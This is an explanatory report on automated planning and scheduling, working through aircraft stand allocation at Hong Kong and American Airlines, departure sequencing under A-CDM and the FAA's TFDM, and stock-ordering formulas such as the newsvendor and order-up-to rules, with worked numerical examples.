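# Automated planning and scheduling in airports, inventory management, satellite operations and military logistics

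## What an automated planner does and when an operation depends on it

Automated planning and scheduling is the use of software to choose actions and assign them times and resources. It is part of both artificial intelligence and operations research, the mathematics of running large organisations. Airports use it to decide where to park aircraft, retailers and manufacturers to order stock, space agencies to choose what a satellite observes, and armed forces to move cargo. This report uses "planner" broadly to mean any program that produces a plan or schedule, whatever its method.

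### Planning and scheduling

A plan lists actions and puts them in order. A schedule, as Bäckström defines it in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011), gives those actions exact times and often must meet deadlines.

Planning starts from a goal. The planner receives the current state of the world, the goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the state to the goal. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, give the usual formal version. A state $s$ is a set of facts. An action $a$ has preconditions, which must be among those facts, and it deletes some facts and adds others, so that the next state is

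$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

In a planner's model, the action of driving a truck from the depot to the port requires the fact "truck at depot", deletes it, and adds "truck at port". Scheduling starts later, once the tasks are set, and decides only their times and resources.

Planning and scheduling can be hard to separate. Bäckström's example is a toy-car factory with nine actions, such as moving the chassis, inflating the tyres and mounting the top. Done one after another, they take 29 time units. Removing unnecessary ordering rules lets some actions overlap and reduces the total to 25. Mounting the top before the wheels saves more time, because the top goes on while another workstation inflates the tyres. (Bäckström prints 16 for this version, but the durations he lists give 18.) Which part to mount first looks like a planning question, but its effect on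 the total time is clear only once somebody has worked out the schedule. A planner that chooses the order arbitrarily can produce a plan with no workable schedule, even when another order would have had one.

Some systems plan and schedule at the same time. The printer controller in *On-line Planning and Scheduling* (2014) searches for each sheet's path through the machine while keeping the start times flexible, and it immediately resolves any clash over a shared part. Parking aircraft is mostly scheduling, because the timetable already fixes which flights come. Moving an army unit overseas needs more planning, because somebody first has to work out which road, rail and sea legs to use.

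### One cycle, with three aircraft

Hong Kong's airport has used a stand allocation system to decide where each aircraft parks. With only three aircraft, a person could do this by hand.

The cycle begins with data on each aircraft's body type and when it needs a stand. F1 is narrow-bodied and needs a stand from 08:00 to 09:00, F2 is wide-bodied and needs one from 09:05 to 10:15, and F3 is narrow-bodied and needs one from 08:30 to 09:30.

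The model is the planner's description of resources, rules, durations and goals. Stand A takes any aircraft, stand B takes only narrow-bodied ones, and the remote stand R takes any aircraft but carries a penalty of 30. Each minute of holding an aircraft adds a penalty of 1, and a stand needs 15 minutes between aircraft. Hard constraints are rules that a schedule may not break, here the ban on wide-bodied aircraft at B and the 15-minute gap. Soft constraints are preferences that a schedule may break by incurring a penalty, here avoiding R and avoiding holding. The objective is the quantity to minimise, here the sum of the penalties. The horizon is the period that the schedule covers, here 08:00 to 10:15. A wide-bodied flight due at 10:20 lies outside it, so nothing in the model keeps A free for that flight.

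A schedule is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint written in the model. The last four words matter. If a digger has blocked the way to A and nobody has entered that fact, a schedule that uses A is still feasible in this sense. For the same reason *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) scores schedules with an independent checker that goes back to the original problem and ignores the solver's own verdict. (A solver is a program that searches for a feasible or best schedule under a stated model.)

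Then comes the search. There are 18 ways to give each aircraft a permitted stand, three for F1 times two for F2 times three for F3. These are the ones worth a look:

| F1 | F2 | F3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, 10 minutes late | B | 10 |
| A | R | B | 30 |
| B | A | R | 30 |
| R | A | B | 30 |
| B | R | A | 30 |
| B | A | B, 45 minutes late | 45 |

The planner selects the schedule in the top row, in which F1 leaves A at 09:00, the stand is ready at 09:15, and F2 waits ten minutes for it. This schedule is only a proposal until it is released. Release turns it into an instruction to people or machines, either because a controller approves it or because the software sends it on automatically.

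Suppose that during execution F1's departure is delayed to 09:25. Stand A will then be ready at 09:40, and holding F2 until then would cost 35. Schedule repair means changing a schedule after a disruption while keeping as much of it as possible. Here it leaves F1 and F3 unchanged and sends F2 to R at a cost of 30. Even if the delay had been known from the start, the cheapest schedule would still have cost 30. But the cheapest repair depends on when the delay becomes known. If that happens at 09:12, F2 has already waited seven minutes, and waiting the remaining 28 costs less than sending it to R, so keeping F2 waiting is now cheapest.

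### Why nobody tries every schedule

A person can list eighteen options on a sheet of paper, but with ten stands and twenty aircraft, any of which can use any stand, there are $10^{20}$ possible assignments. A computer that checks a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Each additional aircraft multiplies the count by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more aircraft in the same time.

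Researchers mostly study this growth on the job shop, a factory problem in which each job must visit a set of machines in a fixed order and each machine handles one job at a time. The largest case in Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, has 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. Each machine could take its jobs in 100! orders, which gives roughly $10^{158{,}000}$ combinations for the whole shop, most of them infeasible. The job shop is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

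NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, so it can still be possible to find good answers to particular cases. Useful methods either rule out huge groups of schedules at once or find an answer without proving that it is the best.

### The main methods

Constraint programming keeps a list of the values still possible for each open decision and removes those that a hard constraint excludes. If F1 is assigned to stand A, for example, the solver removes every start before 09:15 for F2 on that stand. When it can remove no more values, it tries one of those remaining and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. Well-known solvers include IBM's CP Optimizer and Google's CP-SAT. They do well on job shops. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which covers factories with a cap on electric power, reports proofs of the best schedule for ten jobs in under 25 seconds.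 Mixed-integer solvers hit a one-hour limit on several cases. Constraint solvers can also prove that no schedule exists, for instance because the horizon is too short. In *Solving Parallel Machine Scheduling With Precedences and Cumulative Resource Constraints With Calendars* (2025), CP-SAT found provably optimal schedules for 118 of 160 cases and proved another 40 impossible. An operator who gets an impossibility proof knows to drop a task or extend the horizon instead of waiting for a better search.

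Mixed-integer optimisation writes the problem as linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if aircraft $i$ parks on stand $j$ and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be its minutes of holding. The objective is to minimise $30\sum_i x_{iR} + \sum_i h_i$. If F1 goes first, the 15-minute rule on stand A becomes

$$\mathrm{start}_{F2} \ge \mathrm{end}_{F1} + 15 - M\,(2 - x_{F1,A} - x_{F2,A}),$$

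where $M$ is a number large enough to switch the rule off unless both aircraft use A. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound that no real schedule can beat. It then restores the requirement piece by piece. The attraction is that a solver stopped early still reports how far its best schedule could be from the optimum. The weakness shows up even with three aircraft. The relaxed version parks half of F1 on A and half on B, which half-disables the rule, and returns a cost of zero when the true minimum is 10. Rules of this on-off kind are everywhere in scheduling, which helps to explain a finding that *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) takes from an earlier comparison: on job shops, mixed-integer solvers kept up with constraint programming only on small cases.

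Heuristic search uses a rule of thumb to decide where to look for good solutions. In planning, the rule is usually an estimate $h(s)$ of the remaining cost from state $s$. The A* algorithm always expands the state with the lowest $g(s) + h(s)$, where $g(s)$ is the cost so far, and Chen and colleagues note that it returns an optimal plan if $h$ never overestimates. Greedy search uses only $h$, which tends to be faster but does not guarantee an optimal plan. In scheduling, heuristic search more often means local search, which starts with a complete schedule, swaps or shifts a few tasks, and keeps the changes that help. It occasionally accepts a worse schedule to avoid getting stuck. Local search can handle enormous problems, but it cannot show that no better schedule exists, and it can fail to find a feasible schedule even when there is one. In the parallel-machine study, a local search sometimes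 found no feasible schedule for problems where CP-SAT had found the optimum.

A learned policy is a rule for choosing the next decision, trained either on schedules from a solver or by trial and error in simulation. Once trained, it answers quickly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, warn against comparing that speed with a solver's running time, because other software may still have to complete, repair and check the result. They also distinguish policies that only suggest a starting point from policies whose choices bind everything after them. Suppose the best schedule costs 10, but a policy rules it out by fixing F3 on stand A. A solver can then correctly prove that the lowest cost is 30, but only among the schedules the policy left open. Liu and colleagues found four learning-based systems in documented routine use, all in manufacturing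 or chemical processing, and no comparison fair enough to rank learning against optimisation in general.

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can write a plan or schedule directly from a description. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave 360 planning tasks to several models and counted only plans that passed a validation program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner, which ran on a single processor core while the language models needed far more computing power and energy. Any valid plan counted, regardless of quality, and the tasks had no durations, so the result is weak evidence about operations where timing and cost matter. Results on scheduling are more mixed. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, posed 1,132 problems in plain English and allowed no tools.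 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of 13 models, produced a feasible schedule in 55.9% of cases, and the average across models was 15.2%. GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for nearly all the job-shop problems but only 4% of the hardest project-scheduling problems. On plainly worded problems, its typical feasible schedule was 4.3% worse than the best known, but a few were so bad that the mean was 747% worse. Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages should not be taken as an upper limit.

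A language model can instead write the solver. Albrecht and colleagues gave a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, open-source tools and the 100,000-operation job shop. With 30 minutes on 16 cores, the program it wrote produced a schedule 525,515 time units long, 0.6% above a proven lower bound. On the same machine, the commercial solver Hexaly reached 539,566 and CP Optimizer 543,034. The commercial approach stayed ahead on one family of problems with transport robots. Still, this use of a language model looks more promising for an operation that must answer for its schedules, because the finished program is ordinary local search, and staff can rerun it and test its output without the language model.

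### When an operation depends on its planner

An operation depends on an automated planner if it could not handle its normal load on time without one, so it may use a planner every day without depending on it. Three factors determine dependence: the number of decisions, the time available for each, and the fallback method that takes over when the planner fails or misses its deadline.

Whether staff can handle the volume of decisions by hand depends on the number of decisions, the minutes each takes, and the staff hours available. For example, an airport with 600 stand allocations a day at three minutes each would need 30 staff hours, and two controllers on duty round the clock would supply 48. The same calculation is needed for the peak hour, when staff may fall behind even if they have enough hours over the whole day. If a storm forced 200 changes within an hour, the work would take ten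 staff hours, and the two controllers could do only a fifth of it in that time.

People may have enough hours in total to plan by hand but too little time before each decision is due. A buyer placing a weekly stock order has time to think. Airport staff have only minutes to decide what to do with an aircraft that has just landed, and people on the ground cannot send new instructions to a spacecraft while it is out of radio contact.

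The fallback must handle the normal load, and staff must have rehearsed it at that load, because a written procedure that nobody has practised cannot be relied on. It can be simple. For the three aircraft, a controller could send each arrival to the first suitable stand that is free, trying A, then B, then R. F1 gets A, F3 gets B, and F2 goes to R because A is not yet ready. The cost is 30 instead of 10, but every aircraft has a stand, so this small airport benefits from its planner but does not depend on it. The fallback can also be a second planner, in which case the operation still depends on having planning software, but not on one particular program. An operation therefore depends on its planner when staff cannot plan by hand, because there is too much work or too little time, and no rehearsed fallback can handle the normal load.

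Liu and colleagues set a similar condition on automatic release. They count a fallback only if it can produce and recheck an acceptable alternative before the decision is due. Their argument is based on management theory, and there is little field evidence for it. One system in their review had a simple backup rule that its tests never triggered. At Lenovo, the computer maker, staff review and rewrite the software's schedules across 43 production lines, but the published account does not report how often they step in, how many schedules they could handle, or whether they finish in time.

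## Assigning aircraft to stands and departure slots at airports

Parking aircraft is harder at real airports than in the three-aircraft example, because airports split and join stands, close them for repairs, and tow aircraft away during the day to make room for others. In *HKIA SAS*, Chun, Chan and colleagues (1999) describe the rules they built into Hong Kong's Stand Allocation System (SAS), for an airport that may make several hundred stand assignments a day.

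### The stand allocation model

Each period that an aircraft spends on one stand has a variable $x_i$, whose value is the assigned stand. The variable's domain $D_i$, the set of stands still available for that period, initially contains every stand at the airport. An aircraft that moves during its visit has one variable for each period on a stand.

Some hard constraints involve only one aircraft, so the solver can apply them before it searches. It removes from $D_i$ every stand that is too small for the aircraft, closed for maintenance during its stay, or limited to another kind of traffic, such as cargo. A fault may rule out a stand for only some aircraft. For example, if one of the stand's boarding bridges fails, a smaller aircraft may still be able to park there.

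Other constraints involve pairs of aircraft. Let $a_i$ be the time when ground staff put chocks against the wheels, $d_i$ the time when they take them away, and $c$ the clearance that aircraft need to manoeuvre in and out. Two stays $i$ and $j$ can use the same stand only if

$$d_i + c \le a_j \quad \text{or} \quad d_j + c \le a_i.$$

The rule must also cover overlapping stands. One large stand may occupy the same space as two small ones, so an aircraft on the large stand blocks both. Some airports also forbid parking two wide-bodied aircraft side by side, although Hong Kong's new airport needed no such rule.

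Towing lets an aircraft use more than one stand during a visit, so the number of stays also has to be chosen. Suppose an aircraft arrives at 06:00 and leaves at 14:00, its passengers need an hour to get off, boarding takes 75 minutes, and each tow takes 15. The aircraft can stay at the terminal until 07:00, wait on a remote stand from 07:15 to 12:30, and be back at the terminal at 12:45. This frees a terminal stand for nearly six hours, but it uses a tug and crew twice and adds two movements that can run late. In SAS, the minimum times for unloading, parking and boarding are parameters, and the planner uses them to work out when and where to tow.

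The soft constraints are where the airlines' interests come in. An airline wants its aircraft near its own service counters. Arriving passengers want to be close to immigration, and connecting passengers want their two flights close together. Chun and colleagues describe the resulting penalties in words; a common way to write such an objective is

$$\min \; \sum_i p_i(x_i) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, \ell(x_i, x_j).$$

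Here $p_i(s)$ is the total penalty for putting stay $i$ on stand $s$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of passengers who connect between the two flights, $\ell$ is the walking distance between their stands, and $\lambda$ sets how much that walking matters. The second sum makes the problem much harder, because moving one aircraft changes which stands are good for the others. A high $\lambda$ favours an airline that runs a connecting hub over one whose passengers all start or finish their journey in Hong Kong. The Airport Authority allocates every stand centrally and aims to be fair to all airlines, so choosing $\lambda$ is a policy decision that a solver cannot make.

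### A day with the Hong Kong system

Staff in the control tower have used SAS since June 1998, a month before the airport's troubled opening. Planning usually starts after midnight, when traffic is light and the airlines have settled which aircraft will fly which flights. An operator at a separate workstation loads the day's flight schedule, and SAS produces a plan in about three minutes. The operator enters any last-minute changes, confirms the plan and distributes it. The other workstations load the new plan only after the operator confirms it.

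Chun and colleagues say that making an optimised plan by hand takes "at least half a day", but they concede that nobody could compare performance before and after because the airport was new. The figure is therefore an estimate by the people who built the software, who had also built a system for the old airport at Kai Tak. It is still believable, given Huawei's vendor account of automation at Shenzhen's airport, which describes staff who memorised the rules for 225 stands and spent three to four extra hours a day on overnight parking alone.

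During the day, operators enter new arrival and departure estimates, actual chock times and aircraft changes. SAS rechecks all its constraints after each event. When violations reach a set threshold, it shows the flights involved in red.

In one example from the paper, Cathay Pacific flight CPA504 was late leaving stand E2, and another Cathay Pacific flight, CPA403, was due there before the stand would be free. The operator could use a "Why" command to see which constraints caused the penalty. A click then started a schedule repair, and SAS moved CPA403 to S105, a less desirable remote stand, while trying to change the rest of the plan as little as possible. Chun and colleagues report that this kind of repair takes about five seconds and that resolving all of a day's conflicts takes less than a minute.

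It is harder to say whether S105 was the best choice, because that depends on the penalties and on how much anyone trusted the new departure time. If CPA504 had been only a few minutes late, CPA403's passengers might have preferred a short wait on the taxiway. "Why" is useful for finding a wrong rule or a penalty that is too high, but it can't help assess the departure time, because its explanation starts from the time the operator entered.

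Chun and colleagues also claim that SAS "guarantees the solutions to be correct each time every time". This is too strong. As with the blocked stand in the three-aircraft example, SAS can only use information that somebody has entered, so if nobody reports a bridge failure, SAS can assign an aircraft to a stand that cannot serve the aircraft. When every suitable stand is full, no correct assignment exists, and somebody has to decide whether to hold an aircraft or relax a rule.

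Ten developers wrote SAS in roughly four months, with little time for testing, so they built software that simulated thousands of operating scenarios. It found coding errors, and Chun and colleagues remark that some errors appear only after very peculiar sequences of events. This is a good reason to run such tests, but also to avoid promising correctness every time. Running an independent checker on every released plan would have given the claim some support. The paper reports no error count from such a check, and no record of how often operators overrode the system.

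An undated City University of Hong Kong page, *Airport Bay/Stand Allocation*, presents SAS, the 1998 program, as still in use. *Inside the Hong Kong miracle*, a 2024 article from the British air traffic company NATS, describes newer shared software that raises an alert when, for instance, a tug has not reached a stand. Neither source establishes whether the airport uses SAS today.

### Smart Gating at American Airlines

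American Airlines assigns its own gates (the American term for terminal stands) at its hub airports. For decades, planners spent four hours a night on this. Deloitte, a consultancy that interviewed the airline's managers in 2022, describes them dragging flights onto gates from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. and sometimes starting again the next day when flights ran late. An in-house team then spent six months building a planner on top of the old gate software, which reduced planning time to two and a half minutes.

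In AviationPros' *Smart Gating Helps American Airlines Reduce Taxi Times*, a spokesperson says that staff in the hub control centres set the parameters and that assignments are "fully automated" once they start the tool. Deloitte says experienced staff can review a report of the gate changes after each run. American calls the technology machine learning, but the published descriptions do not make clear whether a learned model picks the gates or only predicts arrival and taxi times for a conventional optimiser, which matters to anyone who wants to check the result.

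The headline results come from the airline's own press release, American Airlines' *Straight to the gate this holiday season* (2023).

| Hub | Change that American reports |
|---|---|
| Dallas Fort Worth | Taxi time down 20%, or about two minutes per flight; gate conflicts and gate changes after landing down by more than half |
| Charlotte | Taxi time down by nearly a minute per flight; 11% fewer gate changes after landing |
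| Washington Reagan National | 70% fewer cases in which an aircraft waits at its gate because another blocks the ramp |

The comparison behind these numbers is vague. For Dallas, American measures the improvement "since" testing began in 2021, which suggests a before-and-after comparison, but it gives no baseline period. For Charlotte and Washington, it gives no start date either. The release describes no control group and no adjustment for weather, runway direction or the number of flights. Failing to adjust for the number of flights is a serious problem in any comparison that starts in 2021, when air travel was still recovering from the pandemic. More traffic usually means longer taxi times, so the software's real effect could be larger than reported. But changes in the flight schedule could also have produced part of the gain.

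If a saving of two minutes per flight is 20% of taxi time, the earlier average was ten minutes. At that rate, the 11 hours a day that American reports saving at Dallas corresponds to about 330 flights, a plausible number for a large hub. Dallas accounts for about two thirds of the 17 hours a day the airline reports saving across all its equipped hubs. American also reports annual savings of 1.4 million gallons of fuel and more than 13,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning that much jet fuel produces a little over 13,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the fuel saving works out to just under four gallons per minute of taxiing avoided. American probably calculated both figures from the taxi times, in which case they are not independent evidence of the savings.

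No independent evaluation of Smart Gating appears to exist. AviationPros repeats the airline's figures, and Deloitte relies on the airline's managers. The airline could easily run a convincing test by switching the tool off on randomly chosen days and comparing them with similarly busy days with the same runway direction when it was on. It could also measure how far passengers walk, since choosing gates for the shortest taxi route may put people a long way from their next flight.

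### How a departure gets its time

A good gate plan can make departures worse. When too many aircraft want the runway, an airport can hold some of them at their gates with the engines off, so that they do not burn fuel in a queue. *Impact of Gate Assignment on Gate-Holding Departure Control Strategies* (2013) points out the catch: the next arrival may need the gate. With the symbols used above, an aircraft ready to leave at $d_i$ can wait no longer than

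$$a_j - c - d_i$$

before it delays the next aircraft $j$. If it is ready at 10:00, the next one is due at 10:30 and the clearance is 15 minutes, the most it can wait is 15 minutes. After that, either the held aircraft pushes back into the queue after all or the arrival waits. An airport that packs its gates tightly therefore gives up some of its freedom to hold departures.

European airports set departure times through Airport Collaborative Decision Making (A-CDM), in which the airport, airlines, ground handlers and air traffic control share the same times for each flight. *What is A-CDM*, a set of slides by Cappellazzo for EUROCONTROL, which manages Europe's air traffic network, explains the process. At airports without A-CDM, according to the slides, staff often work from schedules that are months old, or from flight plans that airlines file about three hours before departure and often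 do not update.

The first time in the sequence is the target off-block time (TOBT), when the airline or its ground handler expects the aircraft to be ready to push back. They have to update it whenever the expected time changes. Sequencing software combines the TOBTs with taxi times and the limits of the runway to give each flight a target take-off time (TTOT). From this it works backwards to the target start-up approval time (TSAT), when the crew can ask to start the engines. If $\tau_i$ is the taxi time and the short interval between start-up and movement is ignored,

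$$\mathrm{TSAT}_i = \mathrm{TTOT}_i - \tau_i, \qquad \mathrm{TSAT}_i \ge \mathrm{TOBT}_i.$$

If a flight is ready at 10:00, needs 12 minutes to reach the runway, and the first free take-off time is 10:20, it gets a target start-up approval time (TSAT) of 10:08 and waits the eight minutes on its stand. An airport that assumed an eight-minute taxi from every stand would let this aircraft start at 10:12, and it would reach the runway at 10:24, four minutes late. Under airport collaborative decision making (A-CDM), airports therefore calculate taxi times for individual flights, from past data or with a dedicated tool.

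A flight through crowded airspace also needs a departure slot. EUROCONTROL's network centre issues a calculated take-off time (CTOT), which the airport's departure sequence has to respect. Airports send the centre each flight's target take-off time (TTOT), taxi time and departure route, so an inaccurate target off-block time (TOBT) can cause problems well beyond the airport. Munich Airport, which uses airport collaborative decision making (A-CDM) daily, tells its ground handlers that the TOBT affects everything from their own staffing to EUROCONTROL's slots.

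Under the old rule, controllers served whichever crew first reported ready. Cappellazzo calls the new rule "best planned, best served". It rewards accurate forecasts, but it also gives airlines some reason to declare an optimistic target off-block time (TOBT) to keep their place in the sequence. Inaccurate times make the sequence less reliable.

### One runway in two orders

The order of take-offs matters because of wake turbulence, the rotating air that an aircraft leaves behind it. A lighter aircraft must wait longer behind a heavy one than the other way round. Under the long-standing international rule, a medium aircraft, such as an Airbus A320, must wait two minutes before taking off behind a heavy one from the same point on the runway. A simplified model can assume one minute for every other pair, although real gaps also depend on routes and radar spacing.

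Two heavy aircraft, H1 and H2, and two medium ones, M1 and M2, are all ready for take-off at 08:00.

| Order | Take-off times | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| H1, M1, H2, M2 | 08:00, 08:02, 08:03, 08:05 | 10 minutes |
| M1, M2, H1, H2 | 08:00, 08:01, 08:02, 08:03 | 6 minutes |

Putting the medium aircraft first removes both two-minute gaps. M1 leaves two minutes earlier and M2 four minutes earlier, H1 leaves two minutes later, and H2 still leaves at 08:03. The fourth departure is two minutes earlier than in the first order, but the benefit to later traffic depends on which aircraft comes next. If the fifth aircraft is medium, it must wait two minutes behind H2 and leaves at 08:05, only one minute earlier than in the first order. A planner whose horizon stopped after four aircraft would then overestimate the benefit.

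Now suppose H1 has to leave by 08:01 to keep its slot. The second order is no longer feasible, and the best remaining one is M1, H1, H2, M2, with a total delay of seven minutes. A controller could work that out, but ten aircraft have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Aircraft already lined up on a taxiway may also be unable to overtake each other, which is a strong reason to choose the order while they are still on their stands.

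Separation rules are also becoming more detailed. The ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, includes departure separations tailored to the characteristics of each aircraft type, with a target date of the end of 2030. Finer rules allow shorter gaps between some pairs of aircraft and increase the benefit of using a program to find a good departure order.

### Systems in live use, and systems still on trial

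Large European airports routinely sequence departures at the stand. At Paris Charles de Gaulle, for example, an upgrade to the sequencer that sets target start-up approval times (TSATs) has been complete since 2017, according to the SESAR Deployment Manager, which coordinates the European modernisation programme. Airports have been slower to connect this sequencing to departure management, the software that plans the runway order. The Master Plan aimed for 25 airports to do so by the end of 2022, but a 2024 copy of the plan lists nine that have.

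The American equivalent is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM). It combines a scheduler for the airport surface with electronic flight strips, which replace the paper slips controllers use to track aircraft. According to the FAA's *TFDM Surface Metering*, the scheduler is meant to run all the time, while metering, which assigns waits to departures, is for periods when demand exceeds capacity.

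Counts of airports with TFDM can overstate how many use it to schedule flights, because a tower can use the system's electronic strips without metering flights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Modern Skies Summit* (2026) reported 17 towers with electronic strips, and according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin airport to receive new air traffic control system*, Austin became the 18th airport with TFDM in the summer of 2026. In September 2025, the FAA's *TFDM Implementation Map and Timeline* listed 27 sites for the full system and 22 for a version with strips and scheduling but without metering. FOX 7 Austin now reports a federal target of nearly 90 airports by 2028, which would bring the programme back to about its original size. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, with a 2024 report number, found that rising costs had cut the plan from 89 sites to 49 and that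 deployment was nearly three years late. The auditors also wanted the FAA to fix how TFDM presents critical flight information to controllers.

Live metering at Charlotte began on a small scale. TFDM went into operation there in May 2024, and after several tests the airport ran its first operational metering on 11 December. Rogers and Amen (2025) report in *Surface Collaboration Team (SCT)* that one runway was metered for 32 minutes and another for 19. The two metering programmes covered 47 flights when staff approved them, but many of these dropped out or were never eligible, for instance because they left from a concourse outside the test or already had a take-off time from elsewhere. The remaining 19 flights waited at their gates for a total of 31 minutes, or about 1.6 minutes each, without causing a gate conflict.

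Rogers and Amen count those 31 minutes as taxi time and fuel saved. This is reasonable if each minute at the gate replaced a minute in the queue, but they describe no comparison with a similar unmetered period. Their compliance figures are weaker evidence still. They count a pushback as compliant if it came within five minutes of the target, and on that measure 75% of flights complied on one runway and 91% on the other. But the average wait was only 2.4 minutes on the first and one minute on the second. A crew could have ignored a wait of that length, pushed back when ready and still complied. (The FAA also calls its target a TOBT, although it is the time that the scheduler wants the aircraft to push back, which makes it closer to Europe's TSAT.)

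Charlotte had used a departure scheduler before, in a NASA trial. CLT Airport's *CLT Implements New NASA Technology* describes how it moved from trial to full-time use in the tower that controls the ramp, the area around the gates. By the airport's own figures, it saved passengers 837 hours of delay. Despite the research version's success, its successor was evidently introduced cautiously. Rogers and Amen describe December 2024 as the first time that ramp controllers held flights at the gate for a metering programme with the current tools.

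In September 2026, the FAA began limited use of a newer planner, SMART, around Washington. It uses 200 data streams to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. It plans traffic in the airspace and does not assign gates. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion, and ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* adds that local managers can reject its scheduling proposals. The benefits officials describe, such as fewer delays and less wasted fuel, are still forecasts.

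### Do these airports depend on their planners?

Hong Kong's airport comes close to needing software for its daily stand plan, mostly because of timing. Airlines finalize their aircraft assignments after midnight, so if one person needed half a day to make the plan, it would be ready around noon, after the morning's flights had parked. Several people could divide the work or start earlier with less reliable data, and the basic stand function in the airport's central computer system might have served as a fallback. Chun and colleagues do not report rehearsing either option. During the day, an experienced operator can find a new stand for a single flight such as CPA403, but a storm can create conflicts faster than people can clear them, as crew schedulers at Southwest Airlines found in December 2022.

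American Airlines did not depend on Smart Gating when it introduced it. Its staff had planned gates by hand for decades, finishing by 2 a.m., in time for the morning. The old software is still in place beneath Smart Gating, but staff may lose practice at planning by hand. Sumit Batra, the manager responsible, told Deloitte that people who get used to automation "don't want to go backward", and an FAA official told FOX 7 Austin much the same about controllers who use electronic strips. Paper is the last resort for those controllers, and a manager at Leidos, which developed TFDM, said it would still work if everything else failed. It no doubt would, but the FOX 7 article doesn't mention any rehearsal with a full day's traffic.

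Charlotte can operate without metering. If metering stops, aircraft push back when they are ready and queue at the runway, as they did before, and the main effect is that they burn more fuel.

The European network is the strongest case for dependence on automation. EUROCONTROL (2026) counted 37,298 flights on 2 July, a record that was broken the next day. Spending even one minute on each flight would take more than 620 staff hours, and every slot change alters the load on airspace that other flights need. Nobody could recalculate that by hand in time. People still affect the result, however. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report April 2026* (2026) credits direct actions by its operations centre with reducing delays caused by airport restrictions by 12.2% that month.

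## Deciding what stock to order and where to hold it

Unlike an airport, which knows roughly which aircraft are coming, a retailer has to order stock before it knows what customers will want. An inventory planner therefore has to decide how much extra to order in case the forecast is too low.

### One order for one day

The simplest case is a product that a shop orders once and cannot keep, such as a fresh sandwich. Suppose the shop loses 6 in profit and goodwill for each sandwich it is short, and 2 for each one left over. Daily demand $D$ is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20.

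An order of 100 seems natural, but it is too low. If the shop has ordered $Q$ sandwiches, one more saves 6 when demand exceeds $Q$ and wastes 2 when it does not. It is worth adding as long as

$$6\,P(D > Q) > 2\,P(D \le Q).$$

The best order is where the two sides are equal, which gives

$$P(D \le Q) = \frac{6}{6+2} = 0.75.$$

The shop should therefore aim to meet all demand on three days out of four. For normally distributed demand, this means ordering 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, which is $100 + 0.674 \times 20$, or about 113. Shortages and leftovers then cost an average of 51 a day, compared with 64 for an order of 100. Researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning.

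Now suppose the marketing department runs a promotion that lifts mean demand to 130, and nobody enters it in the planner. The shop still orders 113. The probability of meeting all demand falls to about 0.20 and the average cost rises to about 120, although an order of 143 would have kept it at 51. Every step of the calculation is still correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. (Nike's planning failure in 2001 was far more expensive.)

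### A product that is reordered every week

Most products keep for longer than a day, so leftover units carry over to the next period. The planner starts from the stock record, which lists the units on hand and those already ordered. Suppose there are 320 on the shelves and 300 on the way, 620 in all.

The lead time $L$ is the time between placing an order and receiving it. The review period $R$ is the time between one ordering day and the next. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, according to Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, the lead time is typically five or seven days and the review period four or seven. With a lead time of five days and a weekly review, today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, which is 12 days away. The order-up-to level $S$ is the total to which the planner raises the stock on hand and on order:

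$$S = \mu (R+L) + z\,\sigma\sqrt{R+L}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, and $z$ is 0.674 if the target probability is again 0.75. The first term covers expected demand. The second is the safety stock, held in case demand is higher than expected. If the sandwich were a tin of soup with the same daily demand, $S$ would be 1,200 plus a safety stock of 47, and the planner would order $1{,}247 - 620 = 627$ tins. *ORPR* (2025), a study at Alibaba's rival JD.com, uses this formula as one of its benchmarks.

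If the supplier sells tins only in cases of 24, the planner can't order exactly 627 and has to choose between 624 and 648. There may also be a minimum order or a limit on what fits in the lorry. A buyer or the software then releases the purchase order. The supplier may deliver late or send only part of it, so staff have to count what arrives and correct the stock record, which is used to calculate the next order.

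Shops that track stock continuously can use a reorder point instead of a fixed ordering day. They order as soon as stock on hand and on order falls to the reorder point, which is expected demand over the lead time plus safety stock, here $500 + 30 = 530$ tins. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) found that reorder points rose in shops that received automated recommendations.

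A safety stock of 47 tins is less than half a day's sales. This is so low because the formula assumes that good and bad days largely cancel out and that deliveries always take five days. If a cold spell raised or lowered demand on all 12 days together, the shop would need a safety stock of 162. If daily demand were independent but the lead time had a standard deviation of two days, it would need

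$$0.674 \times \sqrt{12 \times 20^2 + 100^2 \times 2^2} \approx 143.$$

An unreliable supplier can thus matter more than unpredictable customers.

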